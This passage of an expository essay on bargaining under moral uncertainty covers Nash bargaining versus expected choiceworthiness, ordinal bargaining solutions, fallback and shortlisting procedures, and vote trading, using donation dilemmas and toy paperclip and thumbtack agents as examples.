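The rat research is not a serious contender, so Abdullah should presumably choose as if nobody had applied for it. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and uses the worst outcomes as the disagreement point. Without the rat research, that point is 10 for all-species utilitarianism and 0 for the other theory, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Including the rat research lowers the 10 to −50, and the solution changes to cash transfers. All-species utilitarianism now gains 65 from eradicating the disease and 60 from cash transfers. These gains are proportionally so close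 that its preference between the two has little effect.

The remedy is to take the worst outcomes only from options that are not Pareto-dominated. MEC has the same weakness when it must equalise the range or variance of the theories' values to put them on a common scale. In Abdullah's case, equalising the ranges makes MEC switch from eradicating the disease to cash transfers too. Measuring the range only over undominated options prevents this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider Nash bargaining and MEC roughly equal on this point.

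### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum:

log N(a) = p_1 · log(u_1(a) − d_1) + … + p_n · log(u_n(a) − d_n).

This is the average of the logarithm of each theory's gain, weighted by credence. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so, at equal credence, an extra unit of gain raises the average more when it goes to a theory that has gained little. The Nash solution is thus averse to *moral risk*, the risk that an option turns out badly because the theory that favours it is false.

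Suppose two theories are equally likely, their units are comparable, and both get 0 without an agreement. Option b is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second. Under option a, a fair coin decides which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. MEC ranks the options equally, because both have an expected value of 1.5. The Nash product is 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so the Nash solution favours a.

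Aversion to moral risk can justify donors' common habit of splitting their giving between causes. In another of their examples, James wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed budget but doesn't know how to compare reducing poverty with improving animal welfare. One theory strongly favours a poverty charity and another strongly favours an animal charity. Suppose the value of each donation is proportional to its size. MEC sends the whole budget to one charity, unless the two are exactly tied. Under the Nash approach, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, giving a share λ to the poverty charity produces gains proportional to λ for the first theory and 1 − λ for the second. If James has credence p in the first theory, the product λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p) is largest when λ = p, so with 60% credence in that theory he gives 60% of the budget to the poverty charity.

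The drawback is that the Nash approach rates the split only as highly as a lottery that gives the poverty charity the whole budget with 60% probability and the animal charity the whole budget otherwise, because the expected good is the same by each theory's standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as content to toss a weighted coin. They suggest that either returns to donations diminish, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one charity.

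MEC is also indifferent between the split and the lottery, since it too depends only on each theory's expected utility. Unlike MEC, the Nash approach can rank the lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom. This is the main objection to the Nash approach in *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024). An arbitrator who follows the Nash solution has to toss a coin to award one indivisible item to one of two equally placed people. But an arbitrator with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences would never strictly prefer the toss to both of its outcomes.

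Peitler thinks we like coin tosses partly for other reasons. People may care about being treated equally in public, a toss is a natural way to break ties, and it limits what a biased arbitrator can do. Peitler's alternative rescales each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best available option, then maximises the sum, with weights if the parties differ in bargaining power. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive a similar unweighted rule from conditions on social choice, with each party's worst available option set at 0 and its best at 1. Their rule is essentially MEC with equal credences and equalised ranges, and its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.

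Peitler's argument assumes that a group should have the preferences of a single rational agent, but the parties may not want that. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, for example, might accept a coin toss but not a merger.

Some evidence suggests that people find the Nash product a fairer compromise than a sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked survey participants to choose among health policies affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum and the second the larger product. When the two rules gave different results, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. This happened in only about 17% of scenarios with randomly generated numbers. The participants were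 dividing benefits between groups of people and had no lotteries to choose from, so their answers may reflect a dislike of inequality between people, which need not extend to moral theories.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash approach is worse than at least one version of MEC, the one that equalises the spread of the theories' values. They objected to how the Nash approach treats moral risk and to the fact that its recommendations can depend on whether decisions are considered together or separately. They thought the most plausible reason to disagree was that the Nash approach is more resistant to fanaticism. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

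### Giving each theory its own money

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. Their model is a market, in which each theory has a representative who owns part of the person's resources. It works as follows:

1. Each representative receives a share of the resources equal to the person's credence in the theory.
2. If there is no agreement, each spends its share as its theory recommends. This is the disagreement point.
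3. Representatives can sign contracts about how to spend their shares, and do so only if all the signatories expect to benefit.
4. If several contracts would benefit everyone, the Nash solution, in its original version without exponents, selects one.

Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she spends d per cent of her money on deworming and the units are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is

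0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

This rises with d, so under MEC Jane should spend everything on deworming. In the market, no contract would benefit both representatives, so Jane splits her money 60:40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the same split if the disagreement point is worst outcomes. But if the disagreement point is giving nothing, the formula gives 65:35, and the soup kitchens get nothing once her credence in the first theory reaches five-sixths. Kaczmarek and colleagues build the proportional split into the disagreement point, so only a contract can change that split.

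In other cases a contract is clearly worthwhile. Suppose Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is seriously wrong. If the representatives spend separately, one funds a fertility programme, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets. With f, c and m as the shares going to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues assume these values:

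Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Both gains are 0 when f and c are each one half. Their product, 9m² − 100(f − c)², is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets, which gives each theory a gain of 3.

The result changes if Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism. Spending separately is then worth 4 to total utilitarianism and −4 to anti-natalism, so the utilitarian representative would refuse to spend everything on nets. The Nash solution puts about 34% of the money into the fertility programme and the rest into nets.

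Leaving out the exponents also makes the result in this case depend on how Jane counts theories. If she counts total utilitarianism as two identical theories with 35% credence each, their gain enters the product twice and the fertility programme's share rises to about 41%. The version of the Nash solution with exponents avoids this problem, though Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the choice between the two versions as unimportant for their purposes.

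Representatives sometimes have nothing to offer each other. George has saved money for a car. He is confident in a commonsense morality that permits him to buy it or give the money to charity, but he has some credence in a utilitarianism that requires him to give the money away. Giving is permissible on both views, so avoiding moral risk seems to require it, however small his credence in utilitarianism. In the market, the commonsense representative is indifferent to giving up its share of the money and gains nothing from a contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or give only utilitarianism's share and spend the rest on the car.

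### When there is nothing to divide

Many decisions involve no divisible resource. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery to choose which representative decides, and each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. Before the draw, representatives can agree on what the winner will do. They maximise expected utility, so they need cardinal utilities, just as Newberry and Ord's delegates do.

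Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Leaving both open saves some of each. The person deciding gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals have the same moral status, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary has a quarter of a giraffe's status under the assumed numbers.

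| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 |
| Lottery without an agreement | 15 | 7.5 |

Both representatives prefer leaving the shafts open to the lottery, and this is also the Nash solution.

No such agreement is possible when someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that this would be wrong. The lottery then gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option is most likely to win after the negotiations. Like Bostrom's similar "extra trick", this version leaves a small minority with nothing if the minority cannot reach a deal.

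The second version is their answer to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's worry about randomising. It removes the lottery from decisions between separate options but does not fully resolve James's case. If value is proportional to the money spent, his representatives are still indifferent between dividing the budget and drawing lots for all of it. Under the market, the budget ends up divided only because it starts out divided and neither side has a reason to exchange its share for a lottery ticket.

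Kaczmarek and colleagues propose settling which decisions to consider together by counting as options all the plans the person can decide on now. They add that MEC faces a similar problem when it has to normalise the theories' values, so the objection may not favour MEC.

They restrict their account to theories with interval-scale choiceworthiness, which they describe as a simplification. Some of its results need only rankings. Jane can divide her money between deworming and soup kitchens knowing only how each theory ranks the possible divisions. Rankings also show that both total utilitarianism and anti-natalism prefer malaria nets to two programmes that cancel each other out. Cardinal utilities are necessary when the representatives have to judge a lottery, or when the Nash product is used to choose among several contracts that would benefit everyone.

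## Bargaining from rankings alone

The Nash solution stays the same when a party rescales its utilities. If a party has only a ranking, any numbering that keeps the outcomes in order describes its preferences equally well. A solution that works from rankings must therefore select the same outcome under every such numbering, even if each party's outcomes are renumbered differently. Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, call such a solution *ordinal*. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that two parties dividing a continuum have no acceptable ordinal solution.

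### Two parties and a continuum

Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack agents are dividing the universe. Each always wants a larger share, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. We can number the outcomes so that a division giving the paperclip agent a share x has utility x for that agent and 1 − x for the other. The Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that no feasible option Pareto-dominates, then consists of all pairs of utilities that add up to 1. Shapley's argument renumbers this frontier:

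1. Replace each of the paperclip agent's utilities u with √u. This keeps the outcomes in order and leaves 0 and 1 where they were.
2. Replace each of the thumbtack agent's utilities v with 1 − √(1 − v), which also keeps the order and leaves 0 and 1 in place.
3. The division with utilities x and 1 − x now has utilities √x and 1 − √x. These also add up to 1, so the new frontier contains exactly the same pairs as the old one. The disagreement point is still (0, 0).
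4. A solution calculated from the utilities has the same input as before, so it must select the same pair of numbers.
5. An ordinal solution must also select the same division of the universe. It can do both only if x = √x, which means that x is 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the solution gives the paperclip agent a quarter of the universe, with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. After the renumbering, this division has utilities of 0.5 each, and the pair (0.25, 0.75) belongs to a division that gives the paperclip agent a sixteenth. No solution can select both divisions. Unequal weights do not help, because a 60:40 split fails in the same way as an even one.

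Safra and Samet list the four ordinal solutions that remain. One is the disagreement point, two give everything to one party or the other, and the last gives everything to both, which is impossible.

The agents could still agree to cut the universe in half, but they would need a measure of the universe, which neither ranking contains. Half by volume may not be half by mass or usable energy. The Borda rule needed the same kind of outside information to assign sizes to options.

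### How three parties escape

Shapley also found an ordinal solution for three parties that is efficient and treats them symmetrically. It appears in Martin Shubik's 1982 book, and economists call it the Shapley–Shubik solution.

The construction starts with three hypothetical deals. Each leaves one party with its disagreement outcome and lets the other two share the gains, so every party gains in two of the deals. Safra and Samet show that exactly one set of three efficient deals makes each party indifferent between the two in which it gains. Finding this set requires only judgements of indifference, which do not change when the utilities are renumbered.

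If three agents are dividing one universe, we can again use their shares as utilities. The three deals then require x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ + x₃ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ = 1, so each agent gets 1/2 of the universe in both of its deals. The three agents cannot all have 1/2 at once, so the construction repeats with 1/2 as the new starting point. Each new deal gives one agent 1/2 and the other two a share y, where 1/2 + 2y = 1, so y = 1/4. Further rounds give 3/8, 5/16 and so on, each the average of the two numbers before it, and the sequence converges to 1/3.

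With two parties, the same procedure never settles. A deal that leaves one party with nothing gives the other everything, so the first round assigns the whole universe to both. The next round assigns nothing to either, and the procedure keeps alternating between these two assignments. Adding a third party changes this because each agent's share in one deal has to match its share in another.

Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, shows that no ordinal solution satisfies all three of Nash's remaining conditions, which are Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Shapley–Shubik solution is the only ordinal one that satisfies the first two and a weaker version of the third. Under the weaker version, removing options must leave the solution unchanged only if the deals used to construct it remain available. In Kıbrıs's standard numbering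 of the outcomes, the Shapley–Shubik solution maximises the gain of the worst-off party, whereas Nash's maximises the product of the gains.

A group does not have to negotiate through these hypothetical deals explicitly. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game in which three agents make offers to one another in pairs. As the agents get more time to reach an agreement, the equilibrium outcome approaches the Shapley–Shubik solution.

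With four or more parties, a suitable set of deals still exists but may not be unique. Safra and Samet therefore take each party's lowest or highest utility across all suitable sets, depending on whether the current starting point is feasible. Their extension is also ordinal, efficient and symmetric.

Symmetry is a drawback when parties have unequal power or credence. Three parties dividing a single good get a third each, whatever their weights. If one of three moral theories splits into two versions, the four resulting parties get a quarter each, so the split raises that theory's total from a third to a half. Kıbrıs mentions a wider family of ordinal rules, most of them asymmetric, but a group would still need a reason to match a particular rule to its members' weights. It also wouldn't make sense for the paperclip and thumbtack agents to invite a third agent just to make an ordinal solution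 possible, because the newcomer would get a third of the universe.

### Falling back through a short list

Shapley's argument depends on a continuum of divisions, where changing the utility numbers without changing the rankings can move each division into the place of another. With a finite list of options, such a change leaves each option's position in each ranking the same, so a rule can use those positions.

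Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback bargaining*, propose a procedure for bargaining from rankings alone. Each party starts by accepting only its first choice. If no option is acceptable to all parties, each adds its second choice, then its third, and so on, until some option is.

When the options are all paperclips, half and half, and all thumbtacks, the agents agree on half and half in the second round. Majority rule and the Borda rule both gave everything to the paperclip agent when it had 60% of the weight. Fallback bargaining protects the weaker agent, but it does so by ignoring weight entirely. It also selects half and half even if both agents consider it barely better than their worst outcome.

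Madani, Shalikarian and Naeeni apply fallback bargaining to water disputes in *Resolving hydro-environmental conflicts under uncertainty using Fallback Bargaining procedures*. They describe its aim as minimising the greatest dissatisfaction among the bargainers. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) use it to model one person choosing between options, such as apartments, that different criteria rank differently. They list its other names, including "unanimity compromise" and "Rawlsian arbitration rule".

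Other procedures let the parties remove options. To compare them, suppose the paperclip and thumbtack agents have to choose one of four designs for their successor. Design A makes mostly paperclips, B an even mix and C mostly thumbtacks, while D is faulty and makes very little of either.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent | A | B | C | D |
| Thumbtack agent | C | B | A | D |

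Fallback bargaining selects B in the second round. The agents could also take turns striking out one design each until only one remains. Suppose each agent always strikes the remaining design it ranks lowest. If the paperclip agent starts, it strikes D, the thumbtack agent strikes A, and the paperclip agent strikes C, which leaves B. B is also left if the thumbtack agent starts.

### Vetoes, shortlists and honesty

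Arbitration agencies often use a simultaneous procedure called *veto-rank* to let two parties choose an arbitrator. *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, by De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, studies it in theory and in the laboratory. From a list of n names, where n is odd, each party vetoes (n − 1)/2 and ranks the rest. The agency then appoints the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither party vetoed, and breaks ties by lot.

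If both parties are honest, the result is Pareto-efficient and passes the paper's minimal satisfaction test, which requires that each party like the winner at least as much as the middle name in its ranking. But a party may do better by being dishonest. For instance, if both parties know that a candidate is unqualified, each has a reason to let the other veto that candidate.

The four designs show how badly this can go. Each agent vetoes one design and gives the other three 2, 1 and 0 points. The table shows the results when each agent is either honest or tactical. A tactical agent vetoes its rival's favourite and ranks D above B.

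| | Thumbtack agent is honest | Thumbtack agent is tactical |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent is honest | A, B and C tie | C wins |
| Paperclip agent is tactical | A wins | D wins |

When both agents are honest, they veto D, the faulty design, and the other three designs get two points each. If only one agent votes tactically, it gets its favourite, because the other still vetoes D. If both vote tactically, each ranks D above B only to weaken B. Nobody vetoes D, and it beats B by two points to none.

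De Clippel and colleagues prove that no other simultaneous procedure can guarantee that its equilibria always exist, are efficient and pass the minimal satisfaction test, even if the parties know each other's rankings. Procedures with several steps can, but people often fail to reason backwards through a long sequence of moves. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest procedure with these properties and found only one, *shortlisting*, in which one party names (n + 1)/2 candidates and the other chooses among them.

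Shortlisting works because each party can avoid the candidates in the bottom half of its ranking. The first party can shortlist its favourites. The second chooses from more than half of the candidates, so its best option on the shortlist is at least as good as its middle choice. A coin toss can decide who goes first.

A controlled laboratory experiment then compared the two procedures, using real incentives and several pairs of rankings. Shortlisting performed better. Under veto-rank, participants departed from their true rankings in most cases, and a significant share of these departures had strategic motives. A substantial fraction of participants did not rank their favourite first when it was their opponent's worst option and so had no real chance.

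This last finding affects how to read evidence from real disputes. Bloom and Cavanagh studied arbitrator selection in New Jersey in 1980, where each side received seven names. They found no sign of strategic ranking, but their test assumed that strategic parties would still put their true favourite first. De Clippel and colleagues point out that a party may not want to waste its top rank on someone the other side will veto.

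A list of four designs has no exact middle, so the length of the shortlist matters. If the paperclip agent has to name three designs, it names A, B and D, and the thumbtack agent chooses B. If it has to name only two, it can name A and D, and the thumbtack agent has to choose A, which it ranks third. Whichever agent goes first can use D, the faulty design that neither wants, to limit the other's choice.

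None of these procedures includes weights, but some could easily include them. Agents taking turns to strike options could divide the strikes in proportion to power. With six options and five strikes, a 60:40 division would give the paperclip agent three strikes and the thumbtack agent two, so each could rule out that many of its worst options. In shortlisting, a shorter list strengthens the party that writes it. With eleven options and a shortlist of five, the first party can guarantee an option it ranks above at least six others, and the second party can guarantee one it ranks above at least four. Fallback bargaining could require the weaker party to move down its ranking faster. If the thumbtack agent had to accept three designs for each one the paperclip agent accepted, they would settle on A.

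All of them depend on how the options are listed. Suppose the list includes three nearly identical versions of C. The paperclip agent then ranks the options A, B, C₁, C₂, C₃, D, and the thumbtack agent ranks them C₁, C₂, C₃, B, A, D.

| Procedure | Winner with one version of C | Winner with three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback bargaining | B | C₁ |
| Taking turns to strike the lowest-ranked option | B | C₁ |
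| Shortlisting three, paperclip agent first | B | B |
| Shortlisting three, thumbtack agent first | B | C₁ |

In fallback bargaining, the paperclip agent reaches C₁ in the third round, before the thumbtack agent reaches B. When the agents take turns striking options, the paperclip agent runs out of strikes before it can remove every version of C. In shortlisting, the extra versions of C help the thumbtack agent only if it goes first, because it can then fill the whole shortlist with versions of C. Adding options to the list can therefore help a party even if it ranks them honestly.

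Researchers have also designed software agents to negotiate with people using rankings alone. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) combines a theoretical analysis with a human study. It uses rankings because people find it easier to rank outcomes than to give each one a utility.

### Using the risk of breakdown

Parties that can rank some lotteries as well as outcomes have another way around Shapley's theorem. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, define the Nash solution without multiplying utilities. Let X be the set of possible agreements and D the disagreement outcome. Write p·x for a lottery that yields agreement x with probability p and D otherwise. An agreement y* is an *ordinal Nash solution* if, for every x in X and every p from 0 to 1,

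if p·x ≻₁ y*, then p·y* ≽₂ x, and

if p·x ≻₂ y*, then p·y* ≽₁ x.

The symbol ≻₁ means that party 1 strictly prefers the first item to the second, and ≽₂ means that party 2 likes the first item at least as much as the second. If one party would rather hold out for x, at some risk that the talks break down, than accept y*, then the other party must be willing to run the same risk to insist on y* rather than concede x.

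Suppose the agents are comparing an even split with a division that is three-quarters paperclips. The paperclip agent would accept a risk of breakdown of up to 16% to get three-quarters instead of half. The thumbtack agent would accept up to 40% to get half instead of conceding three-quarters. The even split passes this comparison because the thumbtack agent would match any risk the paperclip agent would take. The three-quarters division fails because, at a risk of 30%, the thumbtack agent would hold out for the even split and the paperclip agent would rather give in.

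If both parties maximise expected utility, this test gives the usual Nash solution. Set each party's utility for D at 0. Party 1 prefers p·x to y* when p is greater than u₁(y*)/u₁(x), and party 2 is willing to insist on y* when p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y*). The first condition guarantees the second only if

u₁(y*) · u₂(y*) ≥ u₁(x) · u₂(x),

so y* must have the highest product. This also explains what the product means, which is hard to see from Nash's formula. Unequal power can enter through D, since an agent that would probably win a war has less to lose if the talks fail.

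The word "ordinal" in "ordinal Nash solution" is misleading. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001) note in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* that preferences over the agreements alone are not enough to define the solution, and that Rubinstein and colleagues had to add preferences over lotteries. The solution requires less than the negotiations in a moral parliament do, because every lottery in its definition is between a single agreement and disagreement. But a theory that doesn't compare any such lottery with a certain outcome still can't be included.

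### Parties that do not maximise expected utility

The new definition can include some parties whose preferences break the independence axiom. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, consider two parties dividing a dollar. Party i values a chance p of receiving xᵢ at wᵢ(p)·uᵢ(xᵢ), where wᵢ describes how it responds to probabilities. The solution then maximises

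u₁(x₁)^w₂′(1) × u₂(x₂)^w₁′(1).

Here wᵢ′(1) is the slope of wᵢ at certainty, so it measures how strongly party i reacts to a small risk of breakdown. Only small risks matter because a party asking for slightly more would accept only a small risk to get it. Each party's slope is the exponent on the *other* party's utility, so a party more afraid of breakdown gets less.

Dagan and colleagues discuss a case in which each party values a chance p of an amount y at p^α · y, with its own α greater than 1. If one party has an α of 3 and the other an α of 2, the first gets 40% of the money and the second 60%. If their α were the same, they would get equal shares.

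The definition does not cover every kind of preference. In *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, Grant and Kajii (1995) object that the original assumptions rule out nearly all members of two leading families of alternatives to expected utility, including those that explain the choice paradoxes that inspired such theories. They extend the result to a wider class, which Dagan and colleagues still consider very restrictive. In *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, Hanany and Safra (2000) give exact conditions for a solution to exist and be unique. Dagan and colleagues report that for any party outside Hanany and Safra's family of preferences, there is always a party inside it with whom no agreement passes the test.

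The test can go wrong with Caragiannis, Frank and Roy's quantile agents, each of which ignores any risk of breakdown up to its own number h and treats any larger risk as certain breakdown. Suppose the paperclip agent has an h of 0.3 and the thumbtack agent 0.2. At a risk of 25%, the paperclip agent will hold out for any larger share, however small the gain, while the thumbtack agent will concede anything that leaves it with more than nothing. The only efficient agreement that passes the test gives the whole universe to the paperclip agent. If both have the same h, every efficient division passes, so the test does not help them choose. Shapley's theorem explains why. Renumbering a quantile agent's outcomes does not change its preferences over lotteries, so allowing lotteries adds nothing that could fix a point between the two extremes.

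Dagan and colleagues replace the risk of breakdown with delay. Under their *time-preference Nash solution*, if one party would rather wait a certain time for y than have x* now, the other must be willing to wait equally long for x* rather than accept y now. In the example with the 40:60 division, equally patient parties each get half, because their attitudes to risk no longer matter. This version covers a wider range of parties because it requires no special assumptions about risk. But it assumes that each party discounts the future at the same constant rate, and each party's preferences over delayed agreements then determine a cardinal utility function, as preferences over lotteries did before.

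Even if each agent knows how well it would do without an agreement, that may not be enough if the information is private. *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies two parties who know that disagreement would be wasteful, but not exactly how well the other would do without an agreement. If the Pareto frontier is a straight line, as it is when each agent's utility equals its share of the universe, the outcome of a procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement cannot depend on those private values. Otherwise, an agent that would do badly in a war could claim that it would do well. The Nash solution gives a larger share to a party with a better fallback, so agents would have to verify each other's prospects before they could rely on it.

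## Trading votes across decisions

Parties that face several decisions can each give way on the ones they care less about. *Vote trading*, or logrolling, means giving up one's vote on one decision in return for another party's vote on a different one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the possible gain with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than supporting homeless people. On common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and supporting homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

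| Package | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk, kill one | 10 | −10 |
| Reduce extinction risk, let two die | 9 | 9 |
| Support the homeless, kill one | −9 | −9 |
| Support the homeless, let two die | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny tosses a fair coin for each choice, all four packages are equally likely and the expected value is 0 under each theory. If she instead follows each theory on the choice with higher stakes under that theory, she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, which has a value of 9 under both.

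With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution recommends the two coin tosses if Jenny treats the choices separately, and the compromise if she treats them as one choice among four packages. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this dependence on grouping, because there is no privileged way to divide life into decisions and nobody can consider all of them together. MEC selects the compromise either way if the numbers in the table are comparable, but not if Jenny has to equalise the theories' ranges within each choice, because that makes both choices ties.

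In a moral parliament, the delegates can reach the compromise by trading one vote at a time. Suppose each theory has 50 delegates and the parliament uses proportional chances voting. One utilitarian delegate agrees to vote against killing in return for one common-sense delegate's vote to reduce extinction risk. Each vote changes a probability by one percentage point, so each theory loses 0.01 on the choice it concedes and gains 0.19 on the other. Fifty such swaps raise both theories from 0 to 9.

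With 70 utilitarian delegates and 30 common-sense ones, the expected value without trading is 4 for the utilitarian theory and −4 for the common-sense theory. Swapping 30 votes for 30 raises these to 9.4 and 1.4. The common-sense delegates could instead demand all 70 utilitarian votes against killing in return for their 30 votes on the donation, which would make both values 9. Both sides gain from either deal, but the voting rule doesn't determine how many votes each side gives up.

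### What a ranking of packages has to contain

Like the parliament's other negotiations, these trades need no common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses in which a choice can have higher stakes for one theory than for another. The first compares the sizes of the theories' stakes directly, which requires comparability. Vote trading uses only the second, which is how important the choice is by each theory's own standards, relative to the other choices to be made.

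A ranking can show which choice matters more to a theory, provided that it covers whole packages. Separate rankings of the options in each choice would show that the theories disagree about both choices and determine each theory's best and worst packages. They would not determine the order of the two middle packages, which depends on which choice matters more to the theory. Here both theories rank "reduce extinction risk, let two die" second and "support the homeless, kill one" third.

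Some of the earlier rules can therefore select the compromise from rankings alone if Jenny applies them to the packages. Fallback bargaining selects it in the second round. The Borda rule selects it if each theory has less than two-thirds of the credence.

Whether rankings are enough for a negotiated trade depends on what happens without one. Suppose utilitarianism controls the choice about killing and common-sense morality controls the donation. Without a trade, the result is the third package, which both theories rank below the second, so both favor swapping control. If a coin toss would settle each choice instead, each theory has to compare its second-best package with an equal chance of all four, and a ranking doesn't determine which of those is better.

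Ranking packages also becomes laborious, because the number of packages doubles with each additional yes-or-no choice. Ten choices produce 1,024 packages, and twenty produce more than a million. But such a ranking preserves the absolute priorities that Borda points lose. An assistant with layered utilities would give up all its other votes to win the one on obeying shutdown instructions, and would not trade that vote for anything.

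### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Once there are three parties, a trade between two of them can hurt the third. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock praised vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) because it lets voters act on how much they care about each issue. Riker and Brams replied in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that everyone can end up worse off when everyone trades.

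In one example from *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), three parties vote by majority on six proposals. The table shows what each proposal is worth to each party if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Party 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Party 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

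Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each party gets a total of 2. But party 2 would give up X, worth 2 to it, to stop Y, worth −4. Party 3 would give up Y to stop X. So party 2 votes against X in return for party 3 voting against Y. Both proposals fail, and each of the two parties gains 2, while party 1, which wanted both, loses 6. The other two pairs can make similar trades.

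| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade, defeating X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade, defeating W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade, defeating T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each party gains 2 from each of its two trades and loses 6 from the trade between the other two, so all three end with 0 instead of 2. A party cannot protect itself by refusing to trade, because the other two can still trade with each other.

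### When trading stops

Every trade changes the expected results and may create a reason for another, so Riker and Brams worried that trading might continue indefinitely. *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) studies this question for any odd number of parties and any number of yes-or-no proposals. Votes change hands like ballot papers, so nobody can go back on a deal. The parties judge each trade as if the vote would follow immediately. Their preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether a party wants one proposal to pass does not depend on what happens to the others. Trading stops when no group can exchange votes among its members to reach a result they all prefer. The model uses numbers for convenience, but its results depend only on each party's ranking of the packages.

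If only pairs can trade, and they exchange only the votes needed to change results, trading always stops. To prove this, Casella and Palfrey score each party by multiplying its votes on each proposal by how much it cares about that proposal, then adding the results. Traders swap votes on proposals that matter less to them for votes on proposals that matter more, so their scores rise, apart from a limited number of exceptions. The scores cannot rise forever because the supply of votes is finite.

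Larger groups can trade in circles. In Riker and Brams's example, all three parties could agree to undo their trades, because each prefers 2 to 0, and then start trading again. But at least one sequence of trades always leads to a stopping point, so the parties will eventually reach one if every beneficial trade has some chance of being next.

When any group can trade, including all the parties together, trading cannot stop at a Pareto-dominated outcome, because the parties could still agree on one they all preferred. The result can still be unfair. After defeating X and Y, parties 2 and 3 could trade again to defeat W and V. They would have 5 each, and party 1 would have −8, its worst possible result. Casella and Macé point out that no further trade could then benefit everyone involved in it.

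Buchanan and Tullock also expected vote trading to reach the Condorcet winner whenever there was one. But with separable preferences and one vote each, the only possible Condorcet winner is the result without trading. Any other result decides at least one proposal against the majority's wishes, so it loses to the same result with that proposal reversed. Trading can therefore reach the Condorcet winner only by keeping the original result or returning to it. Casella and Palfrey prove that trading does reach it if there are three parties or two proposals, but not in general.

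Their counterexample has five parties and three proposals. Passing all three is the Condorcet winner, but three trades between pairs of parties lead to a stopping point where only one passes. Three of the five parties would prefer the original result, yet no group can trade back to it. The example also challenges Koehler's argument in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce majority cycles. Here the parties trade even though a Condorcet winner exists.

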